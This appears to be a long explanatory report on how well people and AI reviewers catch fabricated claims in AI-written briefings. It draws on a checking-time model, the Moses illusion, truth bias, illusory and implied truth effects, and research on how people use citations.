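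Suppose that repairing a defect takes R minutes now, and that dealing with a missed one takes c minutes later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. If the chance of a defect is q before checking, the chance that one remains undiscovered after V minutes is q·e^(−V/κ). The chance of finding it in the next minute is about 1/κ of that, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The checker should therefore stop when the chance of a remaining defect falls to κ/(c − R), which Lijo calls q†. The best checking time is κ·ln(q/q†) minutes, or zero if q is already below q†.

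Lijo's example uses five minutes for κ, ten minutes for a repair and ten hours for an escaped defect, which puts q† at about 0.85 percent. If 20 percent of drafts are defective, the best checking time is about 16 minutes. If a better model reduces that share to 2 percent, the best time falls to about 4 minutes. In both cases the checker stops when the remaining risk reaches q†, so about 0.85 percent of finished drafts still contain a defect. That figure falls only if the model's error rate drops below q†, or if q† falls because checking becomes easier or mistakes become more harmful.

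A checker who trusts the model too much stops too early. If the checker believes drafts are ten times more reliable than they are, and the true error rate is high enough, checking takes about 12 minutes less per draft, but the checker misses ten times as many defects. Including the time those defects take up later, the mistake adds a net 33.5 minutes per draft. Underestimating the model's reliability by the same factor adds only about 7 minutes, so it is the safer mistake.

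For simplicity, the model assumes that a draft, unlike the briefing, has at most one important defect. It also assumes that checkers know the error rate and care about the harm from missed defects, which often falls on other people. A checker who ignores that harm has no reason to check. The exact formulas also depend on the exponential law. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the formula for the best checking time failed, but excessive trust never made the work slower or better.

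Skipping checks altogether is justified only if the error rate is below q†, and showing that it is takes many checks. By the rule of three, the worker in the example would need to fully check 352 drafts and find no defects to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.85 percent.

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers, not people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written briefs that each contained nine financial figures, some with one planted error. It could look up figures in company filings, and its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each escaped error. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it checked more figures as the rate rose, but it checked either all or none in 96 percent of its reviews, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. No errors escaped at error rates of 10 percent or more, because nine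 lookups covered the whole brief. The test therefore provides little evidence for or against the prediction that better AI models leave quality unchanged.

The prediction about trust did better. Lijo planted errors in 30 percent of 40 briefs and told the reviewer that the rate was 3 percent. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of the briefs, and 22.5 percent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, so all the remaining errors were in lines it never looked up. When Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, in 26 of 40 reviews it described the 3 percent figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

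## Why do readers miss a false detail inside true text?

The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that showed the error. Human readers are less dependable. They often read a false statement in full without noticing the error, even when they know the fact it contradicts. The main experiments on this used trivia questions, short stories and medical images, not AI-written text, so applying their results to a chatbot's briefing is an inference.

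### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take ...", most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first studied this error, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be faulty, then asked four such questions. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that participants missed the error in 52.3 percent of them despite knowing the relevant facts. When Erickson and Mattson put the name first and asked whether the sentence was true ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark"), the rate fell to 26.5 percent. When they replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared.

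The leading explanation is partial matching, which the psychologist Lynne Reder and her colleagues developed. A person who reads the question searches memory for something that fits its words. "Animals", "each kind" and "ark" all fit the story of the flood. Moses nearly fits, because he is also a major figure in the early books of the Bible, while Nixon has too little in common with Noah to pass as a match. Once enough of the question matches, the answer comes to mind and the person stops comparing, without having checked every word against the remembered story.

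People seem to miss the mistake in a faulty question, rather than notice it and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Reder and a colleague told some participants to report faulty questions and others to ignore small errors and answer the intended question. If people were noticing the errors and ignoring them, the second task should have been harder, because it would have required an extra step. Instead, it was easier, and people made fewer mistakes on it.

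Speckmann and Unkelbach ruled out politeness in another way, by offering "can't say" as an answer. They gave 98 students in Germany 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and told them that some might be unanswerable. The students gave the "Moses" answer to 49 percent of the faulty questions and correctly chose "can't say" for only 39 percent. They also chose "can't say" for 11 percent of the sound questions. In a second experiment, 200 people online answered similar questions and then took a test of the underlying facts, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. Even when they knew the relevant fact, they gave the Moses answer 52 percent of the time.

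Paying people to be careful made little difference. In two further experiments with 613 students, some could win or lose 30 cents on each question, up to a total of 12 euros. They averaged 7.8 Moses answers to the 20 faulty questions, compared with 8.9 for students with no money at stake. They chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing, but did not give more correct answers. The money seems to have made them more cautious but not much better at seeing what was wrong.

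Hard-to-read print has a similar effect. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz report that such print led people to give fewer wrong answers to faulty questions but also fewer right answers to sound ones. Expertise is more useful. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested people on errors in their own fields. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite the study as evidence that expertise weakens the illusion.

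Language models tend to produce likely wording, so their fabrications should usually fit the context, as Moses does in a question about who took the animals on the ark, rather than stand out as Nixon would. A computing researcher could easily miss that the 2023 paper was falsely credited to four prominent scholars, because each name fits the subject.

Claim 47 in the briefing, about Harold Dodge's book on small lots, is harder to catch. Few readers know what Dodge published, so most couldn't recognise the claim as false without looking it up, however carefully they read. Partial matching might affect the lookup too, if a hurried checker takes a search result for Dodge alone as confirmation of the book.

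### Errors that readers later repeat

A reader who misses an error may also learn it. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) asked people general-knowledge questions and, two weeks later, had them read stories containing errors, such as a statement that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, people repeated some of these errors when answering questions they had first got right, including ones they had answered with the highest confidence. The stories misled them just as much about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't. Psychologists call this failure to use existing knowledge "knowledge neglect".

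Readers miss false details even when they have been warned about them. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio warned students that the stories contained errors, but the warning did not make the students rely on the stories any less. Simpler stories, which should have left readers with more attention to spare, did not help either. The students repeated fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still repeated some.

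Showing readers where to look can even backfire. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, printed some phrases in red and asked readers to judge whether they were correct. The red print showed readers which statements to check but didn't give them the right answers, and they became more likely to repeat the errors in red, even those that contradicted well-known facts.

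Supplying the right answer beforehand does seem to help. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* reports that people who had recently studied the correct facts were less likely to learn errors, but that recalling the facts from memory gave no such protection. If this carries over to AI-written text, someone who has just read the source should judge a claim better than someone who relies on memory of it.

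Most of these experiments measured what people repeated later, which is not quite the same as what they missed, because a reader could notice an error and still remember it as a fact. Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, measured both. They adapted an existing 19-page story so that its characters discuss 16 everyday topics, such as whether seat belts save lives. Each reader saw false versions of about half the topics. A separate group of students picked the correct versions 92 percent of the time, so these facts were well known.

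In the first experiment, 28 students simply read the story and then judged whether statements about the topics were true in real life. They were wrong 29.4 percent of the time after reading a false version and 14.5 percent after a true one. Students who had read an unrelated story were also wrong 14.5 percent of the time, so the false versions had misled readers, though the true versions hadn't made them more accurate.

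Another 28 students received a pencil and instructions to correct any statement they thought was inaccurate. On average, they edited 4.25 of the eight false assertions, or 53 percent, and about one of the true ones. Checking reduced the damage. On the later test, their error rate was 18.5 percent after false versions and 14.1 percent after true ones. The benefit came mainly from the errors they had caught. They were wrong about 11 percent of the time on false assertions they had edited and 26 percent on those they had missed, close to the rate for students who had not checked at all.

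The 53 percent figure is probably the best of these estimates of how well people find errors when they search a whole text without consulting sources, but it may be a poor guide to AI-written briefings. The characters in this story gave reasons for their false beliefs, and people expect fiction to contain invented things. Someone reading a briefing for work might be more alert than a student reading a story, but might also trust the text more. The students also already knew most of the relevant facts, while people who ask an AI system for a briefing often don't.

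### Why believing everything is usually accurate

People tend to accept what others tell them, which researchers call truth bias. Marsh and Yang (2017), in *Believing Things That Are Not True*, trace it partly to conversation, which works only if people can normally expect each other to be truthful. They add that everyday speech is full of small errors, so a listener who accepted only exact statements would have trouble following anyone.

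The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people first believe a statement as they understand it and reject it only in a second step, which an interruption can prevent. In a 1993 experiment that Marsh and Yang describe, he and his colleagues asked people to play the judge in robbery cases. The participants knew that the crime reports showed true statements in black and false ones in red. Those who had to do a second task while reading recommended longer sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse, for example by giving the robber a gun.

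Distraction cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) cites later research in which truth bias persisted regardless of people's mental workload. Removing distractions may therefore not be enough to make a reader sceptical.

Timothy Levine, who studies deception, considers the bias reasonable. His truth-default theory holds that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious, and that this serves them well because most statements are honest. He and Hee Sun Park also produced a simple model of how accuracy depends on the proportion of honest statements. If t is the share of statements that are true, a is the chance that a person accepts a true one, and r is the chance that they reject a false one, then their overall accuracy is

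t × a + (1 − t) × r

Here r is the reader's sensitivity and 1 − t is the prevalence of false claims. When almost every claim is true, 1 − t is small, so r hardly affects the total.

*More than true or false*, a study in which people judged claims about science and society, provides realistic values for a and r. When people had no prior leaning on a claim, they accepted 78 percent of the true claims and 46 percent of the false ones, so a is 0.78 and r is 0.54. The table compares a reader who judges at those rates with one who believes everything.

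| Share of claims that are false | Accuracy of a reader who believes everything | Accuracy of a reader who judges each claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 66% |
| 20% | 80% | 73% |
| 3% | 97% | 77% |

Judging each claim is more accurate than believing everything only if at least 29 percent of the claims are false. In the 100-claim briefing, the reader who judges each claim would reject about 21 true claims and catch one or two of the three fabrications, while the reader who believes everything would be right about 97 claims and catch none. Someone who cares only about being right as often as possible therefore does better by believing everything. The calculation changes if missing a fabrication is much worse than doubting a true claim, as it is for a lawyer about to file a brief.

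The arithmetic applies to any text, but the psychological part of the theory comes from research on people who lie to one another, and readers may not trust a machine as much. Acceptance rates also depend on what the reader already believes. In the same study, people accepted 60 percent of false claims that agreed with their beliefs and 29 percent of those that conflicted with them. This may be relevant to the California lawyer whose AI tool supplied fictitious quotations, since the quotations supported exactly the point he wanted to make.

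### Rare errors are easier to miss

A reader's sensitivity tends to fall as errors become rarer, although the table assumes it stays the same. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people searching images often miss targets that seldom appear. Researchers have since studied this low-prevalence effect in airport baggage screening and radiology, where very few bags or scans contain a target.

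In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect among people who label images to train AI systems. They first reanalysed laboratory experiments in which students looked at pictures of white blood cells and decided whether each cell was a blast, which the instructions described as cancerous. Before each block of pictures, the experimenters told the students what share would be blasts. When the share was 10 percent, the students missed 51.1 percent of the blasts on average. As blasts became more common, the students missed fewer of them but mistook more normal cells for blasts.

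This pattern suggests that people require more evidence to call a cell a blast when blasts are rare. If only one cell in ten is a blast, "not a blast" is usually the right answer, so people choose it when they are unsure. The students missed more blasts, but they didn't necessarily become worse at telling the two kinds of cell apart.

Asking more people may not help, because they have the same bias. Suppose three people each miss a target 60 percent of the time and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the group will miss it 65 percent of the time. A majority improves on its members only if each is right more than half the time. In the laboratory data, groups of seven missed more blasts than individuals did when the share of blasts was 10 percent. At the less extreme shares, groups did better.

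Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts made up 20 percent of the images that needed labels. The app mixed in images whose correct labels were already known, and told users whether they had got these right. Blasts made up 20 percent of these feedback images for some users and 50 percent for others. Some users answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

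Users whose feedback images contained the real share of blasts missed about 35 to 40 percent of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 percent of the other cells. Users given balanced feedback missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms. The images that needed labels were equally hard in both groups and contained the same share of blasts, so the difference came from what the feedback had led users to expect.

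The other remedy was to correct the answers afterwards. When nine users who had received the 20 percent feedback answered yes or no and the majority decided, they missed 28 percent of the blasts. Probabilities contain more information, and they turned out to be too low in a consistent way. In one example, about three-quarters of the images that the group rated between 29 and 43 percent likely to be blasts really were blasts. Epping and colleagues used the images with known labels to estimate how far to adjust the group's probabilities, using the formula

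ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the group's original probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β are the values that best fit the known images. A positive β raises every estimate. The correction reduced the group's misses to about 9 percent, with false alarms at about 3 percent. But correcting each user's answers separately raised individual misses to about 60 percent, possibly because each person had labelled too few known images for a stable estimate.

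The field experiment kept the true share of blasts at 20 percent, so it does not show how much more often people would have missed them at 3 percent. Its correction also requires several judges and items with known answers, which someone reading a briefing alone does not have. Balanced feedback might be easier to adapt. An organisation could train its checkers on texts in which half of the claims are planted errors, though the checkers would probably also start to doubt more true claims.

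There is some evidence that the effect extends from images to words. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) varied how many trivia questions contained errors, and people caught a larger share of the errors when errors were more common. People who missed an error were also more likely to use it to answer a later question.

### Reading a text that is 97 percent accurate

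Half of the questions in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments were faulty, as were about half of the assertions in Rapp and colleagues' story. Participants who knew they were looking for errors caught between a third and just over half of them. In the briefing, only 3 percent of the claims are false, and nobody has told the reader to expect any errors. If rarity affects readers of AI-written text as it affects people who answer trivia questions and sort cells, they will catch an even smaller share of the errors.

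Suppose, generously, that a reader recognises each fabrication a third of the time. If the three detections are independent, someone who reads all 100 claims has a 30 percent chance of missing all three fabrications and only a 4 percent chance of finding them all. A second reader would help less than this calculation implies, because a detail that fits its context well enough to fool one person will probably fool another.

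Better AI models would reduce the number of errors but could make each remaining one harder to catch. Suppose that a new model produces one fabrication per briefing instead of three, and that the reader catches only a fifth of fabrications instead of a third as a result. The average number that get past the reader would fall from 2 to 0.8 per briefing, so the briefing would be safer overall even though the reader would miss a larger share of the errors.

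## Do familiarity and a passed check make unchecked claims seem true?

A reader who spot-checks the 100-claim briefing may look up only ten claims but usually reads all 100, often more than once. The other ninety claims become familiar, and some carry citations that nobody has opened. Repetition and citations can both make people more likely to believe a claim without adding evidence for it. A passed check might also make the claims around it more believable, but the evidence for that is weaker and comes mainly from experiments on news headlines.

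### Repeated statements seem truer

In 1977, the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino gave college students three lists of 60 plausible statements, two weeks apart, and asked how sure they were that each was true. The students were unlikely to know the answers. One statement, for example, was that basketball became an Olympic sport in 1925. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other forty were new each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed steady. Repetition raised ratings of true and false statements alike, as Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) note in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*

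People tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on it and found a medium-sized difference in ratings, about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53).

The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which the mind processes something. Reading a statement once makes it easier to process the next time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that headlines people had already seen seemed more accurate to them even when they did not remember seeing them.

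Their first experiment tested how absurd a statement has to be before repetition stops making it seem truer. The 409 participants rated how interesting some statements were, answered unrelated questions for about two minutes and then judged the truth of a longer list. False but plausible trivia, such as the claim that Angel Falls is in Brazil, scored 3.39 out of 6 when new and 3.77 when repeated. Absurd statements, such as the claim that the earth is a perfect square, scored almost the same when new (1.11) and repeated (1.13). However, *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, uses a simulation and a further experiment to argue that repetition increases belief in absurd statements too. Both results could be right, because when almost everyone gives a statement the lowest rating, a small increase in belief may not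 move anyone up to the next point on the scale.

In the second experiment of a 2018 study, 949 people saw 12 news headlines, half of them fabricated, and said whether they would share them. Soon afterwards, they rated the accuracy of those 12 headlines and 12 new ones. Fabricated headlines averaged 1.65 out of 4 when new and 1.77 when repeated (d = 0.25). Few people believed them, but the number whose average rating was on the accurate side rose from 38 for new headlines to 73 for repeated ones. Some participants had first seen the fabricated headlines with a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The warning lowered belief somewhat, but repetition still raised it. In a third experiment, people who returned a week later rated fabricated headlines 1.60 if new, 1.66 if seen once before and 1.70 if seen twice.

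Fabricated details in a mixed output resemble the trivia more than the headlines, because they are plausible and few readers know the truth. Claim 47, about Harold Dodge's book, is a good example.

Knowing the truth doesn't reliably protect people either. In 2015, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues repeated statements such as "A sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots." Some people came to believe the statement more, even though they could answer "kilt" when asked what the skirt is called. According to Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, participants in that study judged false trivia true about 40 percent of the time, even when they could later recognise the statement as false. This resembles the earlier finding that readers pick up errors from stories despite knowing better. Researchers still debate how much knowledge helps, and *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025)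 has reopened the question.

### Repetition in a mostly accurate text

Half of the headlines in the 2018 experiments were false, compared with 3 percent of the claims in the briefing. There is some reason to think repetition has more influence when most of a source's claims are true.

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) argue in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* that trusting repeated statements is a sensible response to good sources. In their formal model, this trust makes people's beliefs more accurate when a source is credible but sometimes wrong.

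A simple example, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose that a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely at first. A source gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong ones at random. An answer that the source gives once has a 90 percent chance of being right. If the source then works out the question again from scratch and gives the same answer, the chance that it is right becomes

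0.9² / (0.9² + 9 × (0.1/9)²) ≈ 0.999

The source's mistakes are scattered, so it is unlikely to make the same one twice. If it answered entirely at random, repetition would be no evidence of truth.

The calculation works only if the second answer is a fresh attempt. Reading claim 47 twice doesn't change the chance that it is true, because both readings are of the same attempt. The same applies when a model copies a claim from the body of a report into the summary. Trusting repeated claims serves people well with reliable sources, but it can mislead them when they reread a single text.

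If this account is right, people should give more weight to repetition when they expect a source to be truthful. Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz reported in 2020 that expecting to encounter falsehoods reduces the illusory truth effect. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a review of the psychology of false news, describes work by Nadarevic and colleagues in which source credibility and repetition together had a robust effect on how accurate people thought information was. Both findings fit the prediction, but the studies varied people's expectations or the source rather than how much of a text was true, so they do not show how much repetition would matter in a text that is 97 percent accurate.

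The experiments described here also leave open whether rereading a draft raises belief in its false parts. Someone who asks an AI system for a briefing, edits the style and rereads it before sending it has seen each claim three times, and none of the experiments put people in that position. A direct test would have some people edit an AI-written draft several times and others only once, then ask both groups to judge its claims alongside new ones. Pillai and Fazio also point out that existing studies typically repeat claims word for word and without naming a source, whereas a draft often makes the same point in different words. Rereading probably raises belief a little, but the size of the increase is a guess.

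How people first read a statement seems to affect whether repetition makes it more believable. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* describes an experiment by Brashier and colleagues in which some people first rated how interesting statements were and others rated how truthful they were. Repetition later raised belief only among those who had rated interest. An editor who reads for style before checking the facts may therefore be more likely to believe a false claim because it is familiar than one who starts with the facts. Starting with the facts presumably helps less with claims that the editor knows nothing about.

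Using an AI model to reread the draft avoids the problem only if the model does not have the same weakness. Bouleimen and colleagues showed four small models a simulated social media feed in which one statement appeared five times, then asked them to rate it along with new statements. Google's Gemma-3-4b-it rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, and this increase was specific to truth rather than part of a general rise in ratings such as interest and importance. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did not rate repeated statements as truer.

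### When the absence of a warning looks like approval

Suppose a colleague marks two claims in the briefing as doubtful and sends it back. The colleague may have checked the other 98 claims and found them true, or may never have looked at them. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) gave that name to the tendency to take a missing mark as a sign of approval. They studied it with news headlines because social media companies had begun to put warnings on false stories but could not check every story.

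Their model treats the reader as someone who reasons by Bayes' rule. Let t be the reader's initial belief that a headline is true, and c the chance that somebody checked it. In the simplest case, fact-checkers make no mistakes and label only false headlines. A true headline then never gets a warning, and a false one escapes with probability 1 − c. The chance that an unlabelled headline is true is

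t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − c))

Suppose a reader thinks a headline is 50 percent likely to be true, and fact-checkers label half of all false headlines as false. If the headline has no label, the reader's belief in it should rise to 67 percent. Belief still rises in the full model, which allows for mistakes by the fact-checkers. But if the fact-checkers also label the headlines they find to be true, then true and false headlines are equally likely to have no label. Belief should then stay at 50 percent, because a missing label is no longer evidence.

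The first experiment had 5,271 participants, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw a "disputed" warning on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the group with warnings, false headlines averaged 0.187 if they carried a warning and 0.229 if they didn't. True headlines averaged 0.530 in the group without warnings and 0.542 in the group with them. The increase for headlines without a warning is real but tiny, about a third the size of the warning's effect.

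The second experiment used a more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. In it, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing each headline, and were told that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on some true headlines. The table shows the percentage of headlines that people would consider sharing.

| Headline | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
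|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a label | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with a label | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines had labels, people became more willing to share the unlabelled ones, including those that were false. When true headlines had labels too, the effect reversed slightly. The participants' explanations fit the model. With only "FALSE" labels, 38.3 percent thought the unlabelled headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0 percent when there were also "TRUE" labels.

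Trusting the unlabelled headlines more was reasonable. In the group that saw only "FALSE" labels, 16 of the 20 unlabelled headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. The increase in trust was therefore justified on average, but wrong for the four unlabelled headlines that were false. Similarly, a clean sample is good evidence about a whole text but poor evidence about any particular unchecked claim.

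Partial labelling can therefore do more harm than good. Going by the first experiment's figures, warnings raise average belief in false headlines if fact-checkers label fewer than about one in five of them. Going by the second experiment's figures, they make people more willing to share false headlines if fact-checkers label fewer than about one in three.

Not every experiment finds the effect. In the 2018 study of repeated headlines, Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on all the false headlines that one group first saw. That group later believed real headlines as much as the group that saw no warnings (2.67 out of 4 in both). But each group had fewer than 500 people, and an increase as large as the one in the first 2020 experiment would be only about 0.03 points on that scale, so the study could easily have missed it. The warnings were also gone by the time people rated the headlines.

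These experiments are an imperfect analogy for spot-checking. The fact-checkers in them labelled false items, whereas a spot-checker mostly confirms true ones. A reader who looks up ten claims also knows that the other ninety are unchecked. The closest match is the group that saw both kinds of label, where people were slightly less willing to share unlabelled headlines than people who saw no labels. That result doesn't support the idea that confirming some items makes the rest seem true. It doesn't rule the idea out for a briefing, though, because the headlines came from many unrelated publishers, whereas the claims in a briefing have one author, and a reader who finds ten of them true has learned something about that author's reliability.

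The implied truth effect applies more directly when one person checks and another reads. A manager who receives the briefing with two corrections cannot tell how many claims the colleague looked up. Software that flags suspicious references creates the same uncertainty. Someone who saw only the five warnings from İlter's first automatic pass might have assumed that the eight fabrications it missed had been verified.

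### Citations that nobody opens

A citation gives the reader somewhere to check a claim, but it may also make checking seem unnecessary, because a sourced claim looks as though someone has already verified it.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The "valid" citations were the top Google results for the chatbot's finished answer, so even these were not its actual sources. The "random" ones came from other participants' questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than when they were valid. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

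Participants rarely checked the citations. Each citation appeared as a number, and hovering over it showed its web address. Ding and colleagues counted hovering as a check, and participants did it for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10 percent. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. When they checked random citations, average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have removed the trust that the citation added, or participants may have checked because they already doubted the answer. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not assign anyone to check.

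In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 people in the United States answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. References raised trust and willingness to share just as much when they were broken or hallucinated as when they were valid. The random links in Ding and colleagues' study did worse than valid ones, perhaps because they often had nothing to do with the question. A fabricated reference usually fits its subject, so a glance at it is less likely to put the reader off.

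In Li and Aral's experiment, references significantly raised trust for three of the nine questions (on AI and jobs, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation) but not for the other six, which included vaccines and healthcare. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that citing sources raised trust more than the other explanations they tested, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources when the question was subjective.

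The effect may also be smaller when the sources are less prominent. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug for high blood pressure. Screenshots with source icons below the answer received the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79 out of 5, but the differences between designs were no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants couldn't open the sources in the screenshots. They also had trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 on average, even though the incorrect answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

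*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people interviewed about Microsoft's Copilot tended to trust linked sources on factual matters, whatever website the link led to. Those who investigated further sometimes found the links irrelevant or misleading. The participants came from a university, where people expect citations to support the text, so people elsewhere might be more suspicious.

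Citations can improve judgement when readers see the evidence itself. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that makes claims about a dataset. Its citations opened a small window showing the steps and results of the analysis behind each claim. People with these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who got no explanation. Showing the program code instead exposed incorrect claims less effectively, perhaps because the code was harder to follow. Warren and colleagues describe a similar result by Kim and colleagues, in which people who verified the sources became better at telling when they could rely on an AI system's answer, though they still sometimes relied on it too much.

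These results differ from Ding and colleagues' mostly because the two ways of showing sources demand different amounts of effort. With a link, the reader has to leave the text, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, whereas with a window beside the claim, the reader only has to compare. Li and Aral found that references made people click more and spend longer on the results. But people who trusted the AI more spent less time on the results, so the readers most likely to accept a false claim may also be the least likely to study its source.

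### When a passed check is evidence about other claims

A reader can reasonably generalise from one claim to another when both depend on the same process. If a reader opens three citations in a report and each page supports its sentence in detail, this suggests that the system read those pages before citing them and probably did the same for the other citations. The inference is stronger if the system's errors usually come in clusters. People reason the same way about a competent colleague, whose careful work on one page is evidence of care on the next.

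The inference fails when parts of a text were produced by different processes, as when the lawyer in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen* used AI to add quotations after the paralegal's check. A single system can also use more than one process. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a referendum. Experts flagged at least one cited source in more than a third of the answers that relied on open web search, usually because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. The problem was concentrated in those answers, so someone who tested the service only on questions it answered from its curated collection would have thought it more reliable than it was. Reading the answers carefully would not have corrected that impression, because some fluent and relevant answers also relied on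 poor sources.

A reader may also check one kind of claim and then trust another. For example, they may confirm several dates, which are easy to look up, and then trust a quotation that the model produced without a source.

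## Which claims do people choose to check, and what does that leave out?

Readers choose which claims to look up, rather than picking them at random as the arithmetic of sampling assumes. Their reasons for choosing a claim affect which fabrications they can find.

### What people say they check, and what they open

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and similar tools. Of the 187 who used such tools, 38 percent said they always verified the output, 51 percent said they did so selectively and 11 percent said they never did. Their decisions depended on how much a mistake would matter, how much they knew about the subject and whether the answer felt right. One respondent was more likely to verify an answer if an error would do more harm, if they couldn't judge it from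 their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. Others didn't check simple facts and general knowledge when little was at stake.

The 38 percent is probably too high. Some people who said they always verified output also admitted relying on AI-written summaries without question. Most respondents already knew that models hallucinate, and the researchers recruited them through a university, LinkedIn and email, so they may be more careful than average. Ryser and colleagues also cite a worldwide study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 66 percent of employees rely on AI output without checking its accuracy. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper on service workers, which found that the main reason for not validating AI-generated content was that no one was paying attention to the errors.

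Click records also suggest that people rarely check. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used browsing data from 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts above its results, people clicked a source cited in the summary in only about 1 percent of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. Many searches are about trivial matters, so the 1 percent figure doesn't measure how people treat answers that matter to them. The researchers collected the result pages in April, so the sources may have changed since people saw them.

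In a smaller study, people rarely checked references even when they had to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students assess answers from nine AI systems, without telling them to look at the references (*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*). The students checked ChatGPT's references most often, hovering over about 22 percent of them and clicking on about 12 percent. They still gave most of the systems an average satisfaction rating above 4 out of 5.

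People may check even less when a text looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its Claude models. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude produced something like a document or a program than when it only answered in the chat. The analysis could not include checks that users made outside those conversations, and some of the tasks, such as designing a web page, may have involved few facts. A briefing looks just as finished but contains many facts.

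Time also limits how many claims people check. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used an experimental tool to check articles based on data. On average, each person highlighted 7.3 claims and reached about six verdicts in 24 minutes. At that rate, checking a briefing of 100 claims would take nearly seven hours. Two participants investigated only claims that the software had picked out.

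When someone can check only a few claims, ranking them by importance makes sense, because an important claim deserves a check whether or not it looks suspicious. Suspicion is a weaker guide. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reads through the results and looks further "if something seems off". That approach would catch an obvious error, such as putting Nixon on the ark, but probably not a plausible one, such as replacing Noah with Moses.

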